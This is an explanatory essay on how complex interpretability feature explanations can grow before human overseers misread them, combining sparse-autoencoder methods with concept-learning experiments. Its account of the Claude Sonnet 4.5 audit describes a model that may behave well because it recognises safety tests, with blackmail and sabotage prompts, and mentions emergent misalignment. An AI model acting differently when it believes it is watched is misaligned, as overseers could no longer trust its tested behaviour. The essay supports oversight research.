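# How complex a feature explanation can become before human overseers stop understanding it

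## What is a feature explanation, and what does it take to understand one?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained AI model between input and output. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, then rewrites that list layer after layer until it can produce the next token. Researchers look for parts of this activity that correspond to something a person could name. A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activity that is strong on some inputs and weak or absent on others. The best-known example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) mention in *Position*, their defence of one tool for finding features. When researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, strengthened this direction, the chatbot brought the bridge into all its answers.

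A *feature explanation* is a statement, in words or as a formula, of which inputs make a feature active or what the feature does to the output. One use of these explanations is oversight, where a person called an *overseer* relies on them to judge whether a model is behaving acceptably. A wrong explanation will mislead the overseer, and a correct one may too if it is too complicated to use. Psychologists have spent decades measuring which kinds of rules people can handle.

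### Where features and their explanations come from

Looking for features in single neurons mostly fails because neurons in language models tend to be *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually address this by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary.

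Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, set out the standard version. Call the model's activity on one token x. An encoder computes one number for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e)

The W and b terms are numbers that the network learns, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some degree. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from the features alone:

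x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activity, which drives most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. The design is based on the assumption that all the text on the internet spans a huge number of concepts, while a single sentence contains very few.

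This training doesn't name the features, so their explanations have to be written afterwards. Because even a modest dictionary has 16,000 features, a language model usually writes them. In the basic method Peng and colleagues describe, researchers collect texts on which the feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, show both sets to a language model, and ask what the strong ones share. To check the answer, a language model marks whether the described concept is present in further texts, and researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's real values. An explanation's *fidelity* is how well it predicts the feature's real activity.

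Han and colleagues point out that many sparse-autoencoder features are still polysemantic, and that different language models often write divergent explanations for the same feature. According to one public description, a feature in the model Qwen3-4b detected English negative contractions ending in "n't". When Han and colleagues tested it, the feature responded to "can't" but stayed at zero for "won't" and "don't". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat every description as a hypothesis. They rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. A label is more trustworthy if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen texts, and more so if it holds up on texts chosen to prove it wrong.

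### The logical form of an explanation

An explanation can be read as a hypothesis about which inputs should activate the feature and which should not. This reading leaves out how strongly the feature activates, which some explanations do include. Han and colleagues, for example, describe one feature as strong on the token "terrestrial" and weaker on fragments of the word. But a short label is usually a yes-or-no claim, and such claims have a logical form.

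Take an invented feature, made up here for illustration. It is active on numbers in dates or prices, but not on years. In the sentence "She paid $40 for 12 chairs on 3 May 2019" it is active on 40 and 3, and inactive on 12 and 2019. Write N for "is a number", D for "belongs to a date", P for "belongs to a price" and Y for "is a year". The explanation becomes:

N and (D or P) and not Y

A *literal* is one basic property, or its negation, as it occurs in a formula. This formula has four: N, D, P and "not Y". A rule joined by "and" is a *conjunction*, and a rule joined by "or" is a *disjunction*. The same feature also has a description in *disjunctive normal form*, which is an "or" of cases, each case an "and" of literals:

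(N and D and not Y) or (N and P and not Y)

The two formulas agree on every input. The longer one works as a checklist, because an input qualifies as soon as one case fits, but it is repetitive and has six literals. A reader who knows that the number in a price is never a year can drop the last "not Y", which leaves five. So the length of an explanation depends on the feature, on how the writer phrases the explanation, and on what the reader already knows.

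These logical forms can be hard to see in ordinary English. Among the labels that Peng and colleagues reprint, "Rabbit" is a single literal and "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range" is a conjunction. "Tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy" could be either of two formulas, depending on whether the tax cuts also have to be for the wealthy. The most misleading word is "and", as in "Japanese characters and specific English words", a label from a 2025 audit of one of Anthropic's models. No token is both, so "and" here means a logical "or". A reader also can't tell which English words count.

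Exclusions also add literals. The public description of a feature in the model Gemma-2-2b mentioned multithreading and lock-related constructs in code. Han and colleagues' replacement adds that "lock", "unlock" and "Sherlock" in ordinary language leave the feature at its baseline. This longer description is more useful to someone who wants to know when the feature will be active. But a more accurate description isn't always longer. For example, the rule "can't" is both shorter and more accurate than "negative contractions ending in n't".

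### What overseers do with explanations

The Japanese-characters label came from an audit that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document for that release, calls it the first such audit of a frontier language model, to the company's knowledge. The worry was that a model might behave well in safety tests because it recognises them as tests, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

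The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. They then ran an early version of the model and the final one on the same sets of prompts, several of which tempt the model to do something bad, such as blackmail someone or sabotage research. They ranked the features by how much their average activity grew from the early version to the final one, and read the labels of the top features. A language model had written most of these labels, and people had rewritten the ones of special interest.

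The published ranking lists ten labels for each of six prompt sets. "Fake or suspicious content" ranks first on two of them and "Machine-generated text" on a third. Labels such as "Colons after JSON field names in schemas" rank close by. The researchers inferred from the labels about fakery and fiction that the final model represented the test scenarios as artificial more strongly than the early version had. In a follow-up experiment, the model took no misaligned actions on 100 test prompts with nothing suppressed. Suppressing directions that the researchers suspected of carrying awareness of being tested raised that rate in some cases, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions.

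The hypothesis came from the labels, and a causal experiment supported it. Anthropic also reports that the ranking turned up no features related to deception or secrecy, but warns that this is far from conclusive. That negative result depends much more on the labels. If a feature responds to concealment and three other things, but its label names only the other three, a person reading the list would miss it.

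Other audits differ mainly in how much people have to read. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why training a model on narrowly bad material, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in general. They started with 2.1 million features and kept the 1,000 whose activity had grown most. They then amplified each of these in turn to find the 10 with the strongest control over the misbehaviour, which they interpreted closely and gave labels like "toxic persona" and "sarcastic advice". They call it a relatively straightforward case, partly because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a 2026 paper on the same phenomenon, required more reading. The researchers classified the top 200 features by hand from their explanations, and most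 had to do with conversation structure, particular tokens or prompt format. By April 2026 Anthropic was also using features to flag training transcripts in bulk, with people reviewing only the most concerning clusters. This evidence suggests that overseers read many short explanations, most of which are irrelevant to what they are investigating.

### Three tests of understanding

Agreeing that a label sounds sensible is a poor test of whether someone understands it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed giving people simplified tasks that an explanation should make possible. Lage and colleagues (2019) turned this proposal into three tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and used them to measure how people handle different kinds of rules. The rules described the preferences of fictional aliens,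 so that outside knowledge could not help participants.

In a *simulation* task, a person uses the explanation to predict an output. For example, they should predict that the invented feature will be active on 900 in "The rent is $900". In a *verification* task, the person sees an output and checks it against the explanation. If a screen highlights 2019 in "since May 2019", the output doesn't match the explanation, which rules out years. In a *counterfactual* task, the person says whether a changed input would change the output. If "chairs" replaces "May" in "on 3 May", the 3 is no longer part of a date, so the feature should no longer be active on it.

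Overseers do versions of all three tasks. They simulate when they guess whether a warning feature will catch a new kind of prompt, and verify when they decide whether an alarm makes sense. They answer a counterfactual question when they consider whether one phrase set off the alarm. This takes more work than the other two tasks because the person has to evaluate the rule before and after the change, and mistakes are easy to make when the rule contains an "or". For example, a feature that responds to any sentence with a date or a price will still respond to a sentence that had both after the price is deleted. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version is harder still because it asks the person to find a change that would produce a desired output.

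All three tasks compare a person's answer with what the explanation implies, so a person can do perfectly on them even when the explanation has low fidelity, meaning that it matches the feature poorly. For example, someone who applies the "n't" description correctly will still be wrong about how the feature responds to "won't".

For *C²R* (2026), a paper on training better sparse autoencoders, three people did the simulation task on 30 real features from two autoencoders. Each person made 450 predictions of feature activity from explanations. Their predictions matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. The aim was to show that the model could stand in for human judges, so readers can learn little from the figure about which explanations people found hard.

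### Finding a rule, remembering it and applying it

Most psychological evidence on rules is about how people discover them. In a typical category induction experiment, a participant sees items one at a time, guesses each one's category and learns whether the guess was right, until the pattern becomes clear. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published the classic set of problems in 1961, and *Comparing methods of category learning* notes that it has been replicated many times. Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, observe that there is less research on how best to teach a concept by stating its rule, even though that is probably how people with good language skills are usually taught.

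An overseer is usually given the rule, which was found by the language model that wrote the label or by a researcher who corrected it. It might take hundreds of examples to work out that a feature responds only to the word "heron", but once somebody has written "the word heron", anyone can apply it. Results from the classic experiments on finding rules are therefore indirect evidence about oversight. They apply to the extent that keeping several conditions apart and combining them is hard both when finding a rule and when applying one.

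Remembering a rule is a separate task that relies on working memory, the small, short-lived store in which people hold information while they use it. A *chunk* is a group of items that a person handles there as one unit. In *How should we measure chunks?*, Gilchrist (2015) gives the example of AWOLNASAMIA, whose eleven letters form three chunks for a reader who knows AWOL, NASA and MIA. The review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that estimates of working memory's capacity have fallen from about seven chunks to about four.

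People who remember a rule don't always follow it either. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but don't try to follow it. Researchers devised a test of goal neglect for patients with frontal-lobe damage and then found the same failure in ordinary volunteers.

An overseer's task is closest to applying a rule that is in view. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that judges whether a person or a machine wrote a text and lists the features that most influenced the verdict. Each feature has a card showing its description, a score for the quality of that description, and the size of the feature's contribution. Shading in the text marks the words on which the feature is active. The reader only has to check the description against the shaded words,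 with nothing to discover and little to memorise.

People can make mistakes even with a rule they have just read. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes experiments in which participants received a perfectly predictive rule and some examples that fitted it. When they classified new items, they were influenced by similarity to the examples, even when this led to errors. Feature explanations often come with examples too, usually the texts on which the feature is strongest, so an overseer could start matching new inputs to those examples instead of checking the rule.

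## Does the length of a rule predict how hard it is to learn?

A natural way to measure an explanation's complexity is to count its literals. Psychologists have tried such counts, mostly on people learning rules from examples rather than people who already have the rule.

### Six ways to sort eight objects

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's 1961 problems used objects with three features, each with two values. If the features are size, colour and shape, there are eight possible objects, such as a small white square or a large black circle. Four of them belong to a category, and the participant has to learn which four.

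There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many of them are the same problem in disguise. "All the small ones" has the same structure as "all the white ones". Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, treats two problems as the same if relabelling the features or their values turns one into the other. That leaves six types:

| Type | Members of the category |
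|---|---|
| I | small objects |
| II | large black objects and small white objects |
| III | small squares and white circles |
| IV | objects with at least two of the properties small, white and square |
| V | small objects except the black circle, plus the large black circle |
| VI | small white square, small black circle, large white circle, large black square |

In the first study, participants learned by guessing, one object at a time. In two later studies, they saw all eight objects already sorted, then had to remember the category and put a rule into words. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, report that the results agreed closely despite these differences. Type I was the easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI.

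The six types of problem were not equally hard, which suggests that people look for a rule. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* points out that people could instead have memorised the eight objects in every problem. If they had, all six types should have been about equally hard.

### From a list to a formula

The order had no simple explanation for almost forty years. Feldman (2000) then proposed, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, that the difficulty of learning a concept is proportional to its *Boolean complexity*, the number of literals in the shortest formula that picks out the same objects.

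To see how the count works, let a stand for "large", b for "black" and c for "round". A prime means "not", so a' is "small", b' is "white" and c' is "square". Letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". The plainest description of a category is a list of its members in disjunctive normal form. For Type III the list is:

a'b'c' + a'b'c + a'bc' + ab'c

These are the small white square, the small white circle, the small black square and the large white circle. Four objects with three features each make 12 literals, and all six types start from a list of this length. The first three objects are small, so a' can move outside a bracket:

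a'(b'c' + b'c + bc') + ab'c

The bracket now contains every combination of colour and shape except black and round. That is the same as "not both black and round":

a'(bc)' + ab'c

This formula has six literals. In words, the category contains the small objects except the black circle, plus the large white circle. Feldman shortened the other lists with similar techniques and got lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for Types I to VI. These lengths match the order of difficulty exactly, including the three-way tie.

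Six types are a small sample, so Feldman tested 41. They fall into six families according to the number of features (three or four) and the number of positive examples (two, three or four). Participants learned to recognise a new species of amoeba from pictures in which the nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. A screen showed all the members of the species, which were the positive examples, in its upper half and all the other amoebas in its lower half. It stayed up for five seconds per positive example, so for 10 to 20 seconds. Participants then saw all 8 or 16 amoebas again in random order, without labels, and pressed a button to classify each one. The families had 20, 22, 27, 44, 45 and 57 participants, or 215 in total.

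In five of the families, the members and non-members differ in number. Feldman tested two versions of each of these concepts, giving the species name to the smaller group in one and to the larger group in the other. The swap doesn't change the length of the rule, because a concept and its negation have the same Boolean complexity. But people did better when the smaller group had the name. Feldman also used this effect to explain why "and" is easier to learn than "or".

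Accuracy fell as formulas got longer. Length and labelling together explained about half of the variance in accuracy across the 76 versions (R² = 0.50, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Within single families, the fit of length alone ranged from 0.37 to 0.98, though two of the families contain only three types, and a line can easily fit three points well. Feldman called the relationship an empirical "law" but acknowledged that it left substantial variance unexplained, especially for concepts with four features. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attributed almost 20% of the variance to labelling. That leaves roughly 30% for length, so length has a real effect on accuracy but one much too weak to be called a law.

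### A shorter formula for Type III

The exact match with the six classic types depended on a mistake. Finding the shortest formula is computationally hard in general, so Feldman used heuristics like the factoring above, which can stop before finding the shortest one.

Go back to the 12-literal list for Type III and group its members differently. The small white square and the small black square are both small squares, so colour doesn't matter and a'c' covers them. The small white circle and the large white circle are both white circles, so b'c covers them. The whole category is then b'c + a'c', or "white circles and small squares", which has four literals. A truth table confirms that the two formulas agree on all eight objects (1 means true and 0 means false):

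| Object | a b c | a'(bc)' | ab'c | a'(bc)' + ab'c | b'c | a'c' | b'c + a'c' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small white square | 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| small white circle | 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| small black square | 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| small black circle | 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| large white square | 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
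| large white circle | 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| large black square | 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| large black circle | 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Type III is therefore as long as Type II, and the theory predicts that people will find them equally hard. In the classic experiments, they found Type III harder. Type IV also gets shorter, with the five literals of (c' + a'b')(a' + b'). Goodwin and Johnson-Laird list the corrected lengths as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10 for Types I to VI. Types III, IV and V have different lengths, although people found them about equally hard. The corrected lengths correctly predict only that Type I is the easiest and Type VI the hardest.

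Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found that some of Feldman's rule lengths weren't minimal. He used a procedure based partly on the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard technique for minimising logical formulas, and later reported that 9 of Feldman's 41 lengths were affected. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird credit several other researchers with the same point, among them Lafond, Lacouture and Mineau, who in 2007 revised the lengths of 148 of the 253 concept types in Feldman's published catalogue. Lafond and colleagues also ran new experiments, in which participants used rules that weren't minimal, of the sort a learner would reach by trying something simple first and then adding exceptions.

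The wrong lengths may have fitted so well because people learn Types III, IV and V as "small, with two corrections". Feldman's formulas for all three begin with a'(bc)', meaning the small objects except the black circle, and each then adds one large object. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* describes the three types in a similar way, with one strategy that sorts all but one member of each category and a different strategy for the leftover. If people do learn them this way, the three types should be about equally hard, and they are. The six-literal formula for Type III could then be closer to what people have in mind than the correct four-literal one. This is an explanation after the fact, but it fits what Lafond and colleagues saw.

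People's descriptions of rules are further evidence that they don't search for the shortest formula. In experiments that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review, participants learned which positions of three switches turned on a light, and then described the rule. Only 2% of the descriptions were minimal. Most were disjunctions, and many used ideas outside "and", "or" and "not", such as two switches being "in the same position". One concept that every theory predicted to be difficult was easy for someone who noticed that the light came on when the switches were all on or all off. This is a single idea, but its formula takes six literals (abc + a'b'c'). Formula length also depends on which logical operators are allowed. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) note that the same 65,536 categories need at most 8 symbols in one logical language and up to 35 in another.

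Other measures do somewhat better or worse on Feldman's data, but none does very well. The measure Feldman proposed in 2006 to replace the literal count breaks a concept into simpler regularities and explains about 50% of the variance. Vigo's measure, based on how far a category stays the same when a feature changes, explains about 42%. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird count the separate cases that remain after a learner drops irrelevant features, and this count explains 57%.

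### Short rules with exceptions

All of these measures score a concept by an exact description of it. But a learner might use a slightly wrong rule and remember where it fails. Two theories quantify this tradeoff between a simpler rule and the exceptions to remember.

One uses the principle of *minimum description length*, which favours whatever gives the shortest total description of the data. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, derive it from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Write H for a hypothesis about the category and D for the data:

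P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log P(H | D) = −log P(D | H) − log P(H) + log P(D)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so a learner can ignore it when choosing between them. If the description length DL(x) of anything is −log P(x), the most probable hypothesis is the one that minimises

DL(H) + DL(D | H)

The first term is the length of the rule, and the second is the length of the corrections a person must add to it to recover the data exactly. A vague rule is short but needs many corrections. Making it exact removes the need for corrections but may make it longer.

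Fass and Feldman tested this with a video game. Fourteen people had to tell allied spaceships from enemy ones by the height of a tube and the radius of a pod, which both varied continuously. The researchers divided the space of possible ships into a 4 × 4 grid, and one class of ship occupied four of the cells. Each person played 12 five-minute games, each with a different arrangement of those four cells.

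Fass and Feldman measured each arrangement by describing it with rectangles. Rectangles come in ten sizes, and one that could go in more places in the grid takes more bits to describe. A 2 × 2 block fits in nine places, so it takes log₂(10 × 9), or 6.5 bits. A single cell fits in 16 places and takes 7.3 bits, so listing four cells separately takes 29.3. The most complex arrangement took 26.9 bits, hardly shorter than a list. For most arrangements, the shortest description was a region larger than the true category, plus a correction. Performance dropped as total length increased, with an R² of 0.38. Fass and Feldman concluded that whatever is incompressible is "incomprehensible". That is a strong word for a moderate correlation, and they acknowledge that the lengths depend heavily on their choice of rectangles.

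Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, apply similar reasoning to logical rules. Their "rational rules" model generates formulas by a series of random choices: whether to add another case, whether to add another condition to the case, which feature to use, and which value it should have. Longer formulas need more choices, so they start out less probable. If P(F) is the probability of formula F before any examples, and Q(F) is the number of examples that F gets wrong, then

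P(F | examples) ∝ P(F) × e^(−bQ(F))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The best rule minimises −log P(F) + bQ(F), so each exception adds b to the total. The model treats exceptions as outliers, and a higher b means outliers are rarer.

Goodman and colleagues illustrate this with nine objects that each have four features, f₁ to f₄. The rule "f₁ is 0" classifies seven of the nine correctly. The rule "f₁ and f₃ are both 0, or f₂ and f₄ are both 0" classifies all nine correctly but has four literals. When b is 1, "f₁ is 0" and another one-literal rule tie as the most probable, at 0.23 each. When b is 6, the four-literal rule is the most probable at 0.059, compared with 0.027 for "f₁ is 0". Showing the same examples N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N, so with practice the model moves from short, approximate rules to longer, more accurate ones.

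For the six classic types, with b set to 3, the model predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%. This matches the observed order, including the near-tie between Types III, IV and V that the corrected literal counts miss. The model averages over many formulas, including short rules that are only partly right, instead of relying on one best formula. It also favours rules that reuse a feature over equally long rules that bring in a new one. Longer rules are still harder in this model, but difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of literals.

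The same paper includes an experiment that is closer to real features, because it has more properties and fewer examples. The researchers showed 47 students amoebas that varied in seven properties, which makes 128 possible amoebas. For each species, the students saw three to six examples and two non-examples for 15 to 30 seconds, then classified all 128 without feedback. The researchers used the model to infer which rule best accounted for each set of answers, and most of these rules involved only one or two of the seven properties. A person who tries to name a feature inside an AI model from a handful of strongly activating texts is in a similar position, and will probably also settle on one or two properties even if the feature's behaviour is more complicated.

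Logical rules may still be an incomplete account of what people learn. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) revisits a large experiment with 108 concepts, 34 of them built only from features and operators like "and", "or" and "not". Participants did much better than chance but made many mistakes, which the paper cites as one reason to doubt that Bayesian inference over logical rules is a complete explanation.

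### Counting the literals in a feature explanation

Counting literals can rank concepts roughly by difficulty. The shortest and longest of the six classic types stay at the ends of the order under every correction, so a concept like "Rabbit" should be much easier to learn than one that needs ten literals. But the count did not separate Type II from Type III (four literals each), and it wrongly separated Types III, IV and V (four, five and six). The count therefore can't justify a rule that feature explanations should have at most five literals.

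Boolean complexity is a property of the concept, but an overseer reads a particular wording of it. "White circles and small squares" and "small objects except the black circle, plus the large white circle" describe the same category, so they have the same Boolean complexity. Most readers would probably prefer the first, but Feldman's experiment didn't test this because his participants saw only examples. For an overseer, it makes more sense to count the literals in the explanation as written, though the learning experiments don't test that measure either.

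Literals in the laboratory were also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a shape is black. The label "Fake or suspicious content", from the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, has only two literals, but each takes judgement. The order of difficulty also changes when properties are hard to separate. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, point out that the classic order holds for adults who sort objects by clearly distinct features. When adults sort colours by brightness, saturation and hue, the order from easiest to hardest is I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Studies of children and rhesus monkeys also found Type II harder than the types that normally come after it. Even for adults with distinct features, the advantage of Type II seems to depend on instructions that encourage them to look for rules or attend to particular features.

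This other order makes sense if people rely on one property at a time. In Type IV, each of the three features alone predicts membership correctly three times out of four. Two features do so in Type III and one in Type V. In Type II, no single feature predicts membership better than chance, although two together determine it. Pape and colleagues capture this by measuring how much uncertainty remains once a person knows some of the features. Averaging over all the features gives the order for colours, and using only the most informative features gives the classic order. An overseer who checks only one property of an explanation would do fairly well with a concept like Type IV but learn nothing from one like Type II, even though Type II has fewer literals.

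A literal count also leaves out irrelevant properties. Snoddy and Kurtz gave the classic problems a fourth property, which had four possible values and no connection to the category. The shortest formulas stayed the same, and people still learned Type I quickly, but most struggled to make any progress on Type IV over a long training period. Ordinary text has far more irrelevant properties, which is a problem for anyone who has to discover what a feature responds to, but less of one for an overseer who already has the explanation.

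The trade-off between length and exceptions applies more directly to feature explanations. When Han and colleagues added exclusions to the description of the multithreading feature, they accepted, in the terms of the rational rules model, a lower P(F) for a smaller Q(F). Whether that is worthwhile depends on b, which the learning experiments can't set for an overseer. In the model, b reflects how likely an odd example is to be noise. An overseer also has to consider how much harm a missing exception could do. A few missing exceptions hardly matter for a feature that responds to colons in JSON files, but they could matter a great deal for one that is supposed to detect deception.

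## Which logical forms come easily, and why is "or" harder than "and"?

The length of a formula depends on which operations the language allows, and Feldman allowed only "and", "or" and "not". Whether one logical form is simpler than another therefore depends on which operations people think with.

### How the language sets the length

Take the concept "red or square, but not both". Someone limited to the three usual operations has to spell it out:

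(red and not square) or (not red and square)

That is four literals, compared with two for plain "red or square". But logicians also use exclusive-or, written XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. In a language that includes XOR, the concept shrinks to "red XOR square", which is as long as "red or square". Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, use this pair to argue that neither count is the objective one.

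The length of a definition can't alone settle which of two words is simpler, because it depends on which words you already have. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which he made up in the 1950s, illustrates this. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "Grue" sounds contrived because its definition is long and mentions a date. But to people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if someone examines the object before the date, green if nobody does), "green" would be the contrived word. They would have to define it as grue if someone examines the object before the date and bleen otherwise.

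Kolmogorov complexity comes close to solving this. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given object, and it also depends on a language, the one the program is in. But a program written in language B will run in language A if it comes with an interpreter, and the interpreter is equally long whatever the object is. So for any object x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter. The choice of language can only shift the complexity by a constant. For a large file the constant hardly matters. A feature explanation has a handful of literals, so the constant could easily be bigger than the explanation.

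The same thing can happen between an AI model and English. A model may have a single direction for something that English can only describe as "this in some contexts and that in others". The overseer then has to read a long explanation because the model's categories don't match ours, even though the feature may be simple in terms of the model's categories.

Changing the language can also reverse which of two concepts is shorter. NAND, which means "not both", is enough to express everything that "and", "or" and "not" can. In a NAND language, "not both red and square" is red NAND square, which has two literals, while "red or square" becomes (red NAND red) NAND (square NAND square), which has four. Someone who thought in NAND should find "not both" easier than "or". Piantadosi and colleagues used this idea by measuring how hard people find many concepts, then working out which language makes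 the easy ones short.

### 108 meanings of "wudsy"

Participants had to discover the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Each screen showed a set of one to five objects: squares, circles or triangles, in blue, green or yellow and in three sizes. Participants judged whether each object was wudsy and then saw the right answers, after which they had to wait five seconds if they had made a mistake. The answers stayed visible for the rest of the task, so nobody had to remember them. The instructions warned that whether an object was wudsy might depend on the other objects in its set.

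Each person saw 25 sets for a concept, or about 75 objects. There were 108 concepts and 1,596 participants, with about 20 people for each of two sequences per concept. They got 78% of the answers right, and guessing would have produced 56%. These are some of the concepts, in thirds by average accuracy:

| Third | Examples |
|---|---|
| Easiest | circle; circle and blue; blue or green; circle or blue; one of the largest, and blue |
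| Middle | circle or blue, but not both; neither circle nor blue; the unique largest; same shape as a blue object |
| Hardest | one of the largest, or blue; same size as a circle; there is a smaller blue object; exactly one object in the set is blue |

All the concepts in the hardest third depend on the other objects in the set, and Piantadosi and colleagues suspect that nobody learned some of them. But this dependence alone doesn't make a concept hard, since "one of the smallest" was in the easiest third.

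Changing "and" to "or" could make a concept much harder to learn. "One of the largest, and blue" was in the easiest third of concepts, while "one of the largest, or blue" was in the hardest. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Suppose a concept is true of a proportion p of the objects and people guess "yes" at the same rate. They will be right p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is 58% if p is 0.3 but only 50% if p is 0.5. Guessing therefore scores higher on concepts that are rarely true, and "and" concepts are rarely true. "And" concepts may also be easier to learn because each positive example is more informative. The thirds are only a rough guide to difficulty.

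The group's average accuracy rose gradually, but many individuals made mistakes up to some point and almost none afterwards, as if they had suddenly seen the rule. On the harder concepts, most people kept making the same mistakes as one another until the end. Piantadosi and colleagues think these people had often settled on a simpler rule that was nearly right. For example, people whose target was "blue, and there is another object of the same shape" may have learned just "blue", which usually worked because there often was another object of the same shape.

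### Which operations people seem to start with

To infer the language, the researchers extended the rational rules model, which favours short formulas, to give recent examples more weight. They fitted versions with different sets of basic operations to people's answers on one sequence of objects, then tested each version on the other sequence.

For concepts that depend only on an object's own properties, the best language had "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if", and it explained 88% of the variance in people's answers. Including "if and only if" makes exclusive-or short to write, because "red XOR square" means "not (red if and only if square)". But people found "circle or blue" easier than "circle or blue, but not both", so exclusive-or doesn't seem to be as basic for them as ordinary "or".

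This is modest evidence for any particular list of operations. The data could not distinguish between the top four languages, and even the NAND language explained 84% of the variance. The preference for short formulas made a much larger difference. The best language explained 60% of the variation in the concepts' average difficulty with that preference and only 6% without it. So people do favour what is short in their own language, but the experiment identifies that language only roughly.

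For the full set of 108 concepts, the model also needed *first-order quantification*, which means statements about some or all of the objects. For example, "the unique largest" means that this object is larger than every other object in the set. The best language also had a built-in operation for saying that at most one object fits a description. Adding these operations raised the explained variance from 58% to 66%.

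*Second-order quantification* makes statements about some or all properties, as in "there is some colour that every object in the set has". The researchers tested a simple version of it, and it made the model's predictions worse whichever other operations the language had. They conclude only that people don't readily use such thoughts when learning from examples, not that people can't have them. A feature explanation like "active when all the items in a list have something in common" has this form, and its difficulty would be easy to miss because the explanation is so short in English.

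### Two meanings of "tallest"

At three points in the experiment, Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to write down what they thought "wudsy" meant, but the answers were too ambiguous to analyse. For example, people wrote "tallest" both when the concept required an object to be taller than everything else in its set and when it allowed ties for tallest.

The researchers take this as some evidence that people weren't representing the concepts in English. Someone could have the exact rule in mind and still describe it with a word that fits two rules, leaving a reader unsure which one was meant. If a feature is labeled as active on "the highest price in a list", an overseer can't tell what should happen when two items both cost $40. The two readings agree on every list without a tie, so the overseer could check dozens of examples and never find out that they had picked the wrong one.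 Adding "including ties" would fix this but make the explanation longer.

Plain English can make an explanation look simpler than it is. "Tallest" is one word, but whoever applies it has to compare the object with every other object and decide how to treat ties.

### How much harder is "or"?

The difference in difficulty between "and" and "or" is among the oldest findings about rule learning. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird credit it to *A Study of Thinking*, a 1956 book by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, and to two papers from the 1960s. In one of those papers, published in 1965, Haygood and Bourne separated learning which properties matter from learning how they combine. They told some participants the relevant properties and had them find the rule, told others the rule and had them find the properties, and had a further group find both.

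Miller (1971), in *Learning set formation and transfer in concept learning*, used the same three conditions with a task in which people chose their own examples. Sixty undergraduates each had a sheet of 81 figures. They picked a figure and scraped off some black wax with a penny to see whether it fitted the concept. These are the average numbers of choices that people needed on their first problem:

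| What people had to find | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| the rule, knowing the properties | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| the properties, knowing the rule | 8.5 | 16.8 |
| both | 8.6 | 25.6 |

"Or" was harder in every condition, and the gap was largest when people knew nothing in advance. One reason may be that a positive example of "or" is less informative. Every figure that fits the rule "large and triangular" has both properties. But a large red square fits "large or triangular", and the learner can't tell whether its size, colour or shape is responsible. An overseer doesn't have this problem, because the explanation names the properties.

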